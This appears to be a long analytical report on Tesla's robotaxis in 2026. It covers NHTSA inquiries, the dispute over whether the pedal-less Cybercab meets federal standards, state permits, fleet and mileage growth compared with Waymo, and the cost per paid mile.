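Tesla is getting closer to the mileage needed to judge how often its taxis cause serious injuries. Kothari reported the company's latest total on 2 December in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, but Tesla did not say whether it included miles with a monitor. To drive ten million miles without one, the fleet would have had to average almost 1.1 million a week since mid-October, about twice its best week up to then, which is possible for a growing service. If Tesla gets past 18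 million driverless miles without seriously injuring anyone, it will have good evidence that its taxis cause serious injuries no more often than human drivers do.

### Open investigations and recalls

Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and sent links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that the agency opened the petition as case DP26010 on 9 October. The case covers an estimated 1,000 cars, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, and lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA was still deciding whether to grant the petition, so it had not begun a full investigation or accepted that the cars have a defect.

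The allegation is easy to test because Tesla records its cars' speed and position. If it is true, a clean injury record would be weak evidence that the cars are safe. A car that passes a school too fast usually hits no one, and three million miles spread over several cities may include few occasions when a child ran into the road as a car was passing.

A second inquiry concerns Tesla's crash reporting. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, AQ25002, after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent on 10 October, asks why each report was late and whether any crashes are still missing. It also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company reportedly blamed on a drunk driver. Some of the delays may have had an innocent cause, as the agency had early information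 about communication faults in the cars. Tesla's answers were due by 21 November 2025. The agency was still gathering information at that point and had not accused the company of breaking the rules.

The audit began before Tesla had any driverless taxis, and a company should notice crashes in its own fleet more easily than crashes in customers' cars. But the audit is still a good reason to treat Tesla's most recent monthly counts as provisional, including the encouraging one for September.

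The third inquiry, PE25012, examines whether FSD breaks traffic laws. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and 4 media reports of cars running red lights, entering the wrong side of the road and going straight on from turn-only lanes. NHTSA also asked about violations at railway crossings, which Austin riders believe Tesla's taxis avoid. The inquiry was then at the preliminary stage, one step below the engineering analysis that the low-visibility investigation has reached.

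This case is about FSD in cars built for sale or lease, and partly about whether the software warns the driver in time. Its relevance to the taxis depends on how much the unsupervised version differs from the one in those cars.

Waymo has also had safety problems, including November's recall filings for 4,488 vehicles and the freeway suspension that followed California's ban. One software fault can affect every car that runs the program, so a recall of that size does not mean that thousands of cars had crashed. A bad update to any large driverless fleet can reach every city overnight, putting more people at risk than a bad human driver, who endangers those nearby.

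The freeway suspension exposes the main gap in Waymo's safety case. Waymo's published comparison stops in June and uses human crash rates from surface streets, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't resolve California's concerns about freeways. Waymo will need a separate safety record for freeways, which have fewer pedestrians and intersections, but where a mistake at full speed is much more likely to kill someone.

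## Whether a car without controls meets US law

A good crash record would not by itself make the Cybercab legal to sell. Every new car sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lights, mirrors, seat belts and much else. NHTSA wrote most of them assuming a person would be driving. That isn't a problem for Waymo's taxis or Tesla's Model Ys, which have the usual controls. But Tesla's plan for cheap taxis in large numbers depends on the Cybercab, which has none. Tesla has certified that the car meets every standard that applies to it, and NHTSA is investigating how it reached that conclusion.

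### How a carmaker certifies its own cars

In Europe, an official body has to approve a new model before anyone can sell it. The United States relies on self-certification, which NHTSA outlined when it announced the Cybercab investigation. In practice it works like this:

1. NHTSA publishes the standards. Each one names the types of vehicle it covers and sets requirements, often with a test procedure.
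2. The manufacturer decides which standards apply to its car.
3. It tests the car, or gathers other evidence that the car complies.
4. It attaches a label certifying that the car meets all applicable standards, and can then start selling it.
5. NHTSA may check later by testing cars or demanding the manufacturer's data. If a car does not comply, the manufacturer normally has to recall it and may have to pay a penalty.

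*NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the law, which forbids a company to issue a certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate was false or misleading in an important way.

Self-certification works well when a test can show whether a car complies, such as whether it stops within a set distance. It works less well when a manufacturer and NHTSA read a standard differently, because the manufacturer can put many cars on the road before the agency responds. Tesla could therefore start carrying passengers in the Cybercab without waiting for NHTSA to agree.

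### Standards written for a driver

The most awkward requirement for Tesla is in the brake standard, FMVSS 135, which requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Service brakes slow and stop a car in ordinary driving, and the Cybercab has no pedals.

Several other standards also assume a human driver. NHTSA plans to change all of those below, and the last column gives its progress by 30 July 2026:

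| Standard | What it assumes | NHTSA's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | A driver needs a display of the gear position | Change proposed |
| 103 and 104, windshield | A driver looks out through glass that wipers and a defroster keep clear | Change proposed |
| 108, lights | Turning the steering wheel back cancels the turn signal | Change planned |
| 111, rear visibility | A driver uses mirrors to look behind | Change planned |
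| 135, brakes | A driver presses a pedal | Change proposed |

Some of these requirements would be pointless in a Cybercab. Passengers don't need a gear display, for example, and NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop that requirement for cars that have an automated driving system and no manual controls.

The brake standard is harder to set aside because it also limits stopping distance, a protection every passenger needs. Shete (2026), in *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation*, described the pedal as a 31-year-old assumption built into the rules. A Cybercab could stop well within the distance limit and still violate the standard's requirement for a foot control.

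### Tesla's apparent argument

Tesla has said very little about how it certified the car. According to Fortune (2026), Tesla said before the launch that it relied on self-certification, and it did not respond to a request for comment on the investigation. It also notified NHTSA that the Cybercabs complied with all *applicable* standards. Anything else about the certification is inferred, mostly from NHTSA's questions and from journalists' reading of the word "applicable".

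Gear Live (2026) gave the simplest version of the argument, that the requirement for a foot-operated brake is not "applicable" to a car without one, and that Tesla can therefore truthfully certify the Cybercab without meeting it. Lambert suggested a broader version, that rules written for cars with human drivers were never meant for cars driven entirely by software.

The simple version of the argument would let a manufacturer escape almost any requirement by leaving out the part it covers. A car with no seat belts, for example, would be exempt from the seat belt rules. This version also misreads the brake standard, which sets a requirement for service brakes, not just for pedals, and the Cybercab has service brakes.

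Lambert's version avoids the seat-belt problem, because seat belts protect passengers whoever is driving, while mirrors are useful only to a human driver. But it requires NHTSA to read an exception for driverless cars into standards that don't contain one, and NHTSA has already rejected a similar reading in a dispute with Amazon's Zoox. NHTSA's current proposals also weaken Tesla's case, because the agency would have little need to remove the pedal requirement for driverless cars if the requirement didn't apply to them.

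Tesla could answer that an agency sometimes changes a rule just to remove doubt. In its summary of the brake proposal, NHTSA mentions clarifying definitions as well as distinguishing between cars with and without manual controls. This is a fair reply, but it would be more persuasive if the foot-control sentence were ambiguous. Tesla's strongest point is that enforcing the requirement would make nobody safer. NHTSA seems to agree, since it wants to remove the requirement, but Tesla has to comply until NHTSA does so.

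Perhaps Tesla certified the cars with a removable wheel and pedals, then took these off before carrying passengers. This explanation would not depend on the word "applicable". NHTSA has asked whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car, and its opening document describes the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" ones. Tesla may well have such equipment, since it has run test drives of the Cybercab with a driver aboard. But Rivers pointed out that removing the controls could conflict with rules against disabling required safety equipment. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA knows whether this happened.

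### The audit and Tesla's secret reply

NHTSA opened its investigation, an "audit query" numbered AQ26002, on 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimated that the audit covered 1,000 cars, far more than Tesla had on the road in Austin. The agency planned to examine the data and process behind the certification, and how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. Tesla's shares fell nearly 6% the next day, erasing the previous day's gains, according to Fortune.

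A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a legal demand with 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath. Lambert reported that an incomplete or untruthful reply could cost Tesla up to $139 million. In Request 10, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla thinks do not apply to a car without a driver. Other requests concern the mirrors, the foot control and the turn signals.

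Tesla had until 30 September to reply. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla responded, but Rivers found that the public version of its answer contained only the sentence "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

Tesla's secrecy is poor evidence that its case is weak, because companies often ask for confidentiality and Tesla's answers probably include engineering data that competitors would like to see. But its view of what a published standard means is unlikely to be a trade secret, and Tesla could have released that part. Zoox also asked NHTSA to keep some material confidential when it applied for an exemption, but the public can read redacted versions of its application and answers.

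### What happened to Zoox

According to Ashraf's *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*, Zoox tried Tesla's approach four years earlier, certifying its own robotaxi in July 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023. In December 2024, its inspectors reported that the car apparently did not meet some of the standards.

Zoox requested an exemption in June 2025 without admitting that it had been wrong. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company maintained that it had certified the cars "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It acknowledged that NHTSA disagreed and considered hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors to be required even in a car built only for automated driving.

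To support its reading, Zoox noted that NHTSA had previously accepted that such cars need no driver's seat and can do without at least some manual controls. Zoox thought this left the status of the other driver's equipment ambiguous, and that NHTSA could settle it with an interpretation. NHTSA's position was that the cars needed an exemption, not just an interpretation.

The company got its exemption on 4 August 2025, and NHTSA closed the investigation that month, according to *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*. This exemption was for demonstrations, a category that NHTSA had until then used mainly for imported vehicles. The conditions, which NHTSA (2025) set out in a letter to Zoox, were strict:

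- Zoox could not keep any fares.
- It had to cover or remove every statement that the cars met all federal standards, and put up labels telling passengers about the exemption.
- It could run no more than 50 cars at first, and none in heavy rain, snow or thick fog.
- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty and ready to stop any car.
- Staff could drive a car remotely only for short jobs such as recovering or repositioning it.

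Zoox therefore opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with free rides. It had applied on 22 August 2025 for permission to operate commercially, and NHTSA granted it on 30 July 2026, a few days before the demonstration exemption ran out. Zoox's first lawful fare came four years after its first certification.

The Zoox precedent is bad for Tesla's legal argument but less worrying for its service. NHTSA disagreed with Zoox about essentially the same missing parts, and Zoox eventually asked for an exemption. But NHTSA did not force a quick end to the dispute. Zoox was already driving its cars in California and Nevada, and it wrote that it expected to keep them on public roads while NHTSA considered the request. Tesla may be counting on similar patience, though it is expanding much faster than Zoox did and already charges for rides.

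### Exemptions and the limit of 2,500

The commercial exemption Zoox now has is a Part 555 exemption, named after a section of the federal regulations. A manufacturer can qualify on any of four grounds. Zoox used the one for cars that are at least as safe overall as compliant cars but that the manufacturer could not sell if they had to meet every standard. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

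NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility, lights and wipers, until 31 July 2028. Until then, Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year. The exemption comes with what NHTSA calls operational authorizations, which it can widen as the technology improves. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm briefing, lists some of the current conditions. Zoox must have remote assistants available at all times, keep its cars off the road in bad weather, report to NHTSA every month and be able to stop the whole fleet if the agency orders it to.

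Tesla's certification matters so much because federal law limits the number of cars without steering wheels only when they need an exemption. With an exemption, Tesla could sell or deploy up to 2,500 Cybercabs in any 12 months, about a week's output at the capacity it now claims. Tesla can build as many as it likes if the car complies without one.

WardsAuto reported in September that Tesla had not applied for an exemption. Besides accepting the limit, Tesla would have to give NHTSA a detailed analysis showing that the Cybercab is as safe as a compliant car. It might also have to accept a ban on driving in bad weather. A service in Texas and Florida could operate under that ban for most of the year, but the ban would make it harder for Tesla to show that cameras can cope with fog and snow.

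Only Congress can raise the limit. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise it in steps to 100,000 cars a year, but the bill never became law. In September 2026, Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* still gave the limit as 2,500, and Baker Donelson's lawyers thought Congress's efforts to update the rules for automated vehicles had stalled. A House draft from May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would create a safety framework for automated commercial vehicles, but the lawyers don't mention any change to the exemption limit in their account of it.

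### What NHTSA has changed in 2026

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the manual brake pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, said the agency had "commenced rulemaking", and Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) confirms that the text published on 26 June was a proposal. Some reports made it sound as though NHTSA had already solved Tesla's problem. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), for example, described the agency as dropping the requirement.

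The change would no longer require a hand or foot brake control in cars that no human will ever drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distances, but NHTSA would provide a different way to test them. Cars that keep manual controls would have to meet all the existing requirements, so a Waymo Jaguar would still need a brake pedal.

On the same day, NHTSA abandoned AV STEP, a separate plan from January 2025 to create a national programme for overseeing automated vehicles, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA has instead been rewriting the standards individually and making exemptions easier to get.

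Some of the July measures did take effect. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced the Zoox exemption and an interim final rule, a kind of rule that an agency can bring into force before it has dealt with public comments. The new rule lets NHTSA extend an exemption to cars that a company built before receiving it, whereas exemptions previously covered only cars built afterwards. This could be very useful to Tesla, which already has a fleet of Cybercabs.

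NHTSA also said in July that it intended to update the standards on mirrors, lights, dashboard controls and several other features. In October it made further proposals for cars that only software can drive. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, thought the timing favoured Tesla. The proposals would probably help Tesla most because it wants to build so many cars. But Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel either, and NHTSA was asking how to remove regulatory barriers to such cars in a 2019 notice, before the Cybercab existed.

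By early December, NHTSA did not appear to have finalized any of its proposed changes to the standards. The agency said in September that it hoped to finish in the coming months and that the existing standards would remain in force until then. Tesla probably needs several of the changes, because a car that met a new brake standard could still break the rules on mirrors.

### How the dispute could end

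If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, Tesla can build Cybercabs without a federal limit. Other companies could then use the same argument, and Zoox could reasonably ask why it needed an exemption. NHTSA is therefore unlikely to fully accept Tesla's reading, since it would have to reverse a position it held firmly enough to make Zoox give in.

NHTSA could instead find that the cars do not comply. A recall would be difficult because no simple repair adds a working brake pedal to a car designed without one. Tesla could ask the agency to rule that the noncompliance has no real effect on safety, which would spare the cars already on the road from a recall but would not allow Tesla to make more. Tesla could also go to court, or apply for an exemption as Zoox did and accept the limit of 2,500 cars a year.

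Perhaps the most likely outcome is that NHTSA changes the standards before it settles the dispute. Axios described Tesla's strategy as a game of chicken, with the company betting that Washington will rewrite the rules before the disagreement matters. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had been open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years, and said "I feel like we have a partner there". He has some grounds for confidence, since the regulator and the company both want cars like this on the road and disagree mainly about what should happen first.

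New standards would settle the legal status of Cybercabs that Tesla builds after they take effect. They would not necessarily cover earlier ones, because a car has to meet the standards in force when it is built. The longer NHTSA takes, the more cars Tesla will have built whose legal status is in doubt, and Tesla's plan to sell some of them to private owners would complicate a recall.

### Permission from the states

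Federal law governs how companies build cars, but each state decides who may operate them on its roads. Even a ruling from NHTSA entirely in Tesla's favor would not by itself let the company carry passengers in every state.

Under a 2025 law, Texas requires companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to get an authorisation from its Department of Motor Vehicles. The company itself declares, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic laws and reach a safe stop if the system fails. The department can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. Florida requires less than Texas and has allowed fully automated cars to drive with no human operator since 2019. The cars must meet certain safety and insurance requirements, but the service needs no special permit. Neither state has to change its law for Tesla to add cities there.

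California's rules are much stricter. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deploying driverless cars publicly. Carrying paying passengers also requires approval from the Public Utilities Commission. Waymo has gone through this process, while Tesla still uses drivers in the Bay Area because it lacks the permits to remove them. California could admit Tesla under existing law, but Tesla would have to give regulators the evidence they require.

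A state can also let a company in but limit the size of its fleet. Tesla asked to run 5,000 robotaxis in Nevada, but the state allowed only 10, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Tesla plans to open in Las Vegas, where 10 cars would be enough for a demonstration but not for much of a taxi business.

Texas, Florida and California also require automated cars to comply with federal safety standards, though California expressly accepts a federal exemption instead. If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab does not comply, Tesla could have trouble keeping it on the road even in the states that have welcomed it, and would have to use its Model Ys instead.

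## Whether Tesla can run enough cars cheaply enough

Even if regulators leave the Cybercab on the road, Tesla has to charge less for a ride than Waymo and build enough taxis to rival it. By early December 2026 Tesla's fleet was less than a third the size of Waymo's, but it was driving almost three times as far each week as it had in mid-October.

### Counting the cars

Fleet counts are easy to misread because they measure different things. On the evening of 2 September, according to GDN Online, Texas had 988 Waymos and 420 autonomous Teslas on its register, including 45 Cybercabs. Tesla had 314 earlier that day, so a company's registered fleet can grow by a third within hours when it files its paperwork.

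A registered car may also not be in service yet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet at the start of September, including more than 300 cars in Austin, 100 in Dallas, more than 50 in Houston and a few dozen in San Antonio. That makes roughly 500 in Texas, about half the number on the register. Some of the estimates are minimums, but Waymo was probably also testing cars in the state or preparing them for service.

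| Date in 2026 | Company | Vehicles | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Waymo | 3,500 | National fleet |
| 2 September | Tesla | 420 | On the Texas register, including 45 Cybercabs |
| 2 September | Waymo | 988 | On the Texas register |
| October | Waymo | 4,000 to 4,500 | National fleet |
| November | Waymo | 4,488 | Vehicles in its recall filings |
| 2 December | Tesla | More than 1,300 | Whole fleet, both models |
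| 3 December | Tesla | More than 1,000 | Cybercabs in Texas |

The June figure comes from Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), and the October range comes from Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). Kothari took Tesla's total of 1,300 from Robotaxi Tracker, which combines public records with sightings by volunteers.

Tesla itself gave the figure of 1,000 Cybercabs at the shareholder meeting, Modern Robotics reported. Tesla builds the car in Texas, so some of the 1,000 could be parked outside the factory and not yet in service. Even so, the Cybercab went from a small part of Tesla's Texas fleet to most of it in three months.

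### Driverless miles

Miles are a better measure than cars because a parked taxi adds nothing to them. Lambert gave the figures behind the Austin chart that prompted Musk's boast in October:

| | Tesla, week to 18 October | Waymo, weekly average for April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 438,000 | 406,000 |
| All cities | 558,000 | 3.9 million |

The figures in the two columns are at least three and a half months apart. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so its spring average was the newest figure available, while Tesla reports every week. Tesla's Austin mileage had also just risen 30% in seven days. In the spring, Tesla would have been far behind. Fox Business reported that Tesla's taxis had driven a total of about 380,000 miles without a monitor by 22 July. Waymo was driving more than that in Austin every week.

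Tesla has grown very quickly since then. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, noted how sharply the total had risen in the six weeks before the Cybercab's launch, and it has since risen much faster:

| Date in 2026 | Total driverless miles | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | 100,000 |
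| 18 October | 3.1 million | 330,000 |
| 2 December | 10 million | 1.1 million |

The last row assumes that all ten million miles were driverless, which Kothari could not confirm. 财闻 describes them that way, citing Tesla's safety report, and the running mileage counter on Tesla's website also supports this. In *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, a post on the Chinese site Sina, 常岩CY (2026) reported that Tesla had raised the counter's speed to about 230,000 miles a day. A month and a half earlier it had been about 80,600 a day, or 564,000 a week, almost exactly the driverless mileage that Tesla reported for mid-October. If the fleet's daily mileage rose steadily between those two rates over 45 days, it would have added seven million miles to the 3.1 million, for a total of 10.1 million.

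Tesla was probably driving about 1.6 million driverless miles a week at the start of December. The counter is Tesla's own estimate, not a report of a particular week, but it fits the totals well.

Musk's boast about Austin is therefore probably true by now, at least in miles. Austin accounted for 78% of Tesla's driverless mileage in October. Even if that share has since fallen to half, Tesla would still be driving about 800,000 miles a week there, twice Waymo's spring average.

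Waymo still drives more miles than Tesla nationally. Its latest national figure, from the spring, was 3.9 million miles a week, 2.4 times Tesla's current pace, and it has grown since then. In California, which accounts for more than half its driving, Waymo covered 18% more miles from July to September than in the previous quarter. If its driving elsewhere grew at the same rate, it was covering about 4.6 million miles a week by the end of the summer, 2.9 times Tesla's current pace. The freeway suspension in November may have reduced its mileage since.

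### How soon Tesla could catch up

Suppose Waymo drives G times as far as Tesla, Tesla's mileage grows by a fraction t each week, and Waymo's grows by w. Tesla then draws level after this many weeks:

ln G / ln((1 + t) / (1 + w))

In October, Waymo's spring mileage was seven times Tesla's, and Tesla's latest weekly growth in Austin was 30%. At that rate, Tesla would have reached Waymo's spring mileage in about seven weeks, around 9 December. At 5% a week, it would have taken about 40 weeks. Tesla actually grew by nearly 18% a week from mid-October to early December, and by 2 December its mileage was still less than half of Waymo's spring figure.

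| Gap at the start | Tesla's weekly growth | Waymo's weekly growth | Weeks to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 30% | 0% | 7 |
| 7.0 | 5% | 0% | 40 |
| 2.9 | 18% | 0% | 6 |
| 2.9 | 18% | 2.6% | 8 |
| 2.9 | 5% | 2.6% | 46 |

The 2.6% is the growth Waymo would need to expand from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, as it plans. If Tesla keeps up its recent pace, it would draw level by the end of January whether or not Waymo grows that fast. If Tesla slows to 5% a week, it would not catch up until the autumn of 2027.

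Tesla's recent growth is unusually hard to extrapolate because it came from removing monitors and extending the service's hours as well as from adding cars. Tesla can remove the monitor from each car only once, and it can't run the service for more than 24 hours a day. Its roughly 1,300 cars now average about 180 miles a day each, slightly more than the 160 or so that Waymo's averaged in the spring. Further growth will have to come mostly from more cars. To keep growing at 18% a week, Tesla would need to add about 230 cars next week, 275 the week after and more than 1,000 a week by mid-February.

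Tesla could also match Waymo's mileage without carrying as many people. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) shows how far mileage and rides can diverge, using figures that Waymo has to file with the state. From July to September, Waymo's California mileage rose 18%, while its rides fell 3% to 4.08 million. Its taxis drove 47.9% of their miles with no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter.

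Hubbard suggested several possible reasons. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, moved cars around to prepare new areas, or positioned them badly while freeway service was returning after a pause. September was better, with a record 1.53 million rides. Still, a company can add a lot of miles without adding riders. Tesla announces its miles but not its passenger numbers, so its fleet could be much busier or much emptier than Waymo's.

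### Building the cars

Tesla has said it can make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, or about 2,400 a week. At that rate, it would take about a week to build enough cars to match Waymo's mileage. Its actual output seems to be far lower. Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, said in October that every new Cybercab was going into the company's own fleet. The number of Cybercabs registered in Texas is therefore a rough guide to production. It rose from 45 to more than 1,000 in 13 weeks, an average of about 73 a week, or 3% of stated capacity.

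This estimate could be too low if Tesla has sent many cars to other states for testing. It could also be too high, since NHTSA's audit already put the number of Cybercabs at 1,000 in September, which suggests Tesla had built many of them before registering them. A new production line normally starts slowly, so the factory may be able to build cars much faster than it has recently. Tesla may also see little reason to build quickly while it is still checking which streets the cars can handle, and while NHTSA could still limit it to 2,500 a year. But we can infer very little from the capacity figure about how many Cybercabs will be carrying passengers next summer.

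At the shareholder meeting, Musk set a long-term aim, with no date, of building one Cybercab every ten seconds, or about 3.2 million a year. At 48 kilowatt-hours per car, Tesla would need about 150 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, 25 times what it needs for its current capacity of 125,000 cars. Musk's pay package has a nearer target of one million robotaxis in operation, which would take eight years to reach at current capacity even if none wore out.

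Waymo's plans are smaller but still ambitious. Dimauro (2026) reported in Semafor's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company would use some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also reported a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026.

Waymo will probably miss its interim target of 8,000 cars by New Year. Its fleet grew from 3,500 in June to about 4,500 in November, or roughly 45 cars a week, and it would now have to add more than 500 a week. Reaching 20,000 by the following New Year would take about 260 a week from mid-November. A lack of money probably won't stop it, since even at $100,000 a car, 16,000 more would cost $1.6 billion, about a third of the new debt. But Waymo depends on other manufacturers for its vehicles, including vans from the Chinese company Zeekr, and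 has to fit them with its own computers and sensors.

In one week in October, Waymo also announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about ten times the area Tesla covered when it opened in Houston. Herger reported that Waymo was preparing to enter another dozen American cities and ten other countries.

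### Waiting times, drop-offs and two seats

A small fleet makes for long waits. If free taxis are scattered at random over an area, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is

½ × √(area / number of free cars)

Tesla started offering rides in Houston in April with two cars for about 24 square miles. When both were free, the nearest would have been 1.7 miles from a customer on average. If both were busy, the customer would have had to wait for a ride to end. With 50 free cars in the same area, the average distance would fall to about a third of a mile.

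The long waits and missing cars that Reuters found in Dallas and Houston last spring are about what you would expect from this arithmetic, and both problems should have eased as the fleet grew. Expanding the service area can reverse some of that improvement, as Tesla did in early December by adding Austin's northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Tesla has to add cars at least as fast as it adds territory to keep waits from getting longer.

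In Dallas, the taxi also stopped 15 minutes' walk from the address the reporter had asked for. More cars would not have fixed this, because the drop-off point depends on which streets and kerbs the software can use. The same is true of the 70-minute Cybercab ride in Austin that should have taken ten. Such detours hurt Tesla as well as the passenger, because the car could have carried several other people in that time.

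Some testers have had a better experience. Road to Autonomy's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxi Miami Field Report* rated the Miami ride above the publication's earlier ones in Austin and Houston. The car pulled over for an ambulance and drove through two deeply flooded stretches at eight miles an hour. But when a piece of bark fell from a tree in a car park, the car did not move for four minutes and 45 seconds. The delay was harmless there but would be a nuisance on a busy street, and a company with thousands of taxis would have to deal with many such stops every day.

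Because the Cybercab has only two seats, Tesla also needs Model Ys in every city, and groups of three or more have fewer cars to choose from. If three-quarters of Tesla's available taxis in a city are Cybercabs, the nearest Model Y will on average be twice as far away as the nearest car of either kind. Every Waymo can take a group of three, so Waymo can send whichever available car is closest. Kothari reported that Tesla also plans a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals and a larger vehicle, the Robovan. Those might solve the problem, but neither is in service.

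### The cost of a paid mile

Passengers pay only for the miles they ride, so their fares also have to cover the empty ones. The cost of each paid mile is

(car price / lifetime miles + running costs per mile) / (1 − share of empty miles)

If a car lasts 300,000 miles and drives 40% of them empty, a $30,000 car costs $0.17 per paid mile before running costs, and a $100,000 car costs $0.56. The $30,000 is close to the Cybercab's retail price of $29,990, although Tesla's cost to build one could be higher or lower. The $100,000 is an assumed cost for a Waymo with its sensors. The 300,000-mile lifetime is also an assumption, and a car driving 180 miles a day would reach it in about four and a half years.

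Waymo's latest California data replace the assumed 40% with 47.9%, which raises both costs a little. Running costs make a much bigger difference. They include electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance, parking and remote staff. Electricity is a small part of the total for the Cybercab, which uses so little that at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour it would cost about 2.5 cents a mile. If everything together came to 50 cents a mile for both companies, the results would be:

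| Cost per paid mile | $30,000 car | $100,000 car |
|---|---|---|
| 40% empty, car only | $0.17 | $0.56 |
| 47.9% empty, car only | $0.19 | $0.64 |
| 47.9% empty, with running costs of $0.50 a mile | $1.15 | $1.60 |

Tesla's cheaper car costs 70% less per mile than Waymo's counting only the car itself, but only 28% less once running costs are included. On Waymo's average California ride of 4.25 miles, Tesla would save about $1.90. This is a useful advantage on a short trip, but it isn't enough to make taxi rides radically cheaper. If falling sensor prices brought Waymo's car down to $60,000, the saving would fall to about 80 cents.

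Tesla's advantage would be larger if robotaxis wore out sooner. If they lasted 150,000 miles, the saving over a $100,000 car would double to about $3.80 a ride. Tesla might also have lower running costs, since it can repair and charge the cars itself.

But Tesla could lose its whole cost advantage if it had too few passengers. If both cars had the same running costs, a Cybercab that drove 62% of its miles empty would cost as much per paid mile as a $100,000 Waymo with 47.9% empty miles. This is a danger for a company that plans to build hundreds of thousands of cars, because each extra taxi in a city shortens waits but makes it harder to keep the others busy.

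Empty miles also take staff time. Hubbard counted 161,824 times that Waymo's remote staff helped a car in California from July to September, about four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile stayed the same as in the previous quarter even though more of the cars were empty, so Waymo's cars needed help about once every 200 miles with or without a passenger. Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive a stuck car, which probably takes longer than giving advice. If Tesla's cars need help as often as Waymo's, the extra labour could offset part of the saving on hardware.

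There is little sign of a price war so far. The passenger who took the long detour in Austin paid $20, roughly the market rate, but one fare is weak evidence. Tesla also has no reason to discount rides while it has too few cars to meet demand. It could cut prices later, but so could Waymo, which has Alphabet's backing. To drive Waymo out of business on price, Tesla would need a cheaper vehicle and either much lower running costs or much busier cars.

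### Cybercabs for private owners

Tesla could enlarge its network without paying for every car if it sold Cybercabs to people who then used them as taxis. It opened orders in November 2026, but only to selected customers (AFP, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). A Cybercab costs $29,990 plus $299 a month for Tesla's "Autonomy Subscription". The price includes the first month of the subscription, and buyers must put down a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit (Klender, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, 2026).

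The subscription is compulsory because the car has no steering wheel and can't move without the software. Over five years it adds $17,641, for a total of $47,631 before electricity, insurance and repairs. Someone who rode 12,000 miles a year would pay about 79 cents a mile, before subtracting the car's resale value. *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Musk has said the monthly fee is too high, so Tesla may lower it. The current monthly fee of $299 would pay for about 15 taxi rides at $20 each, without buying a car.

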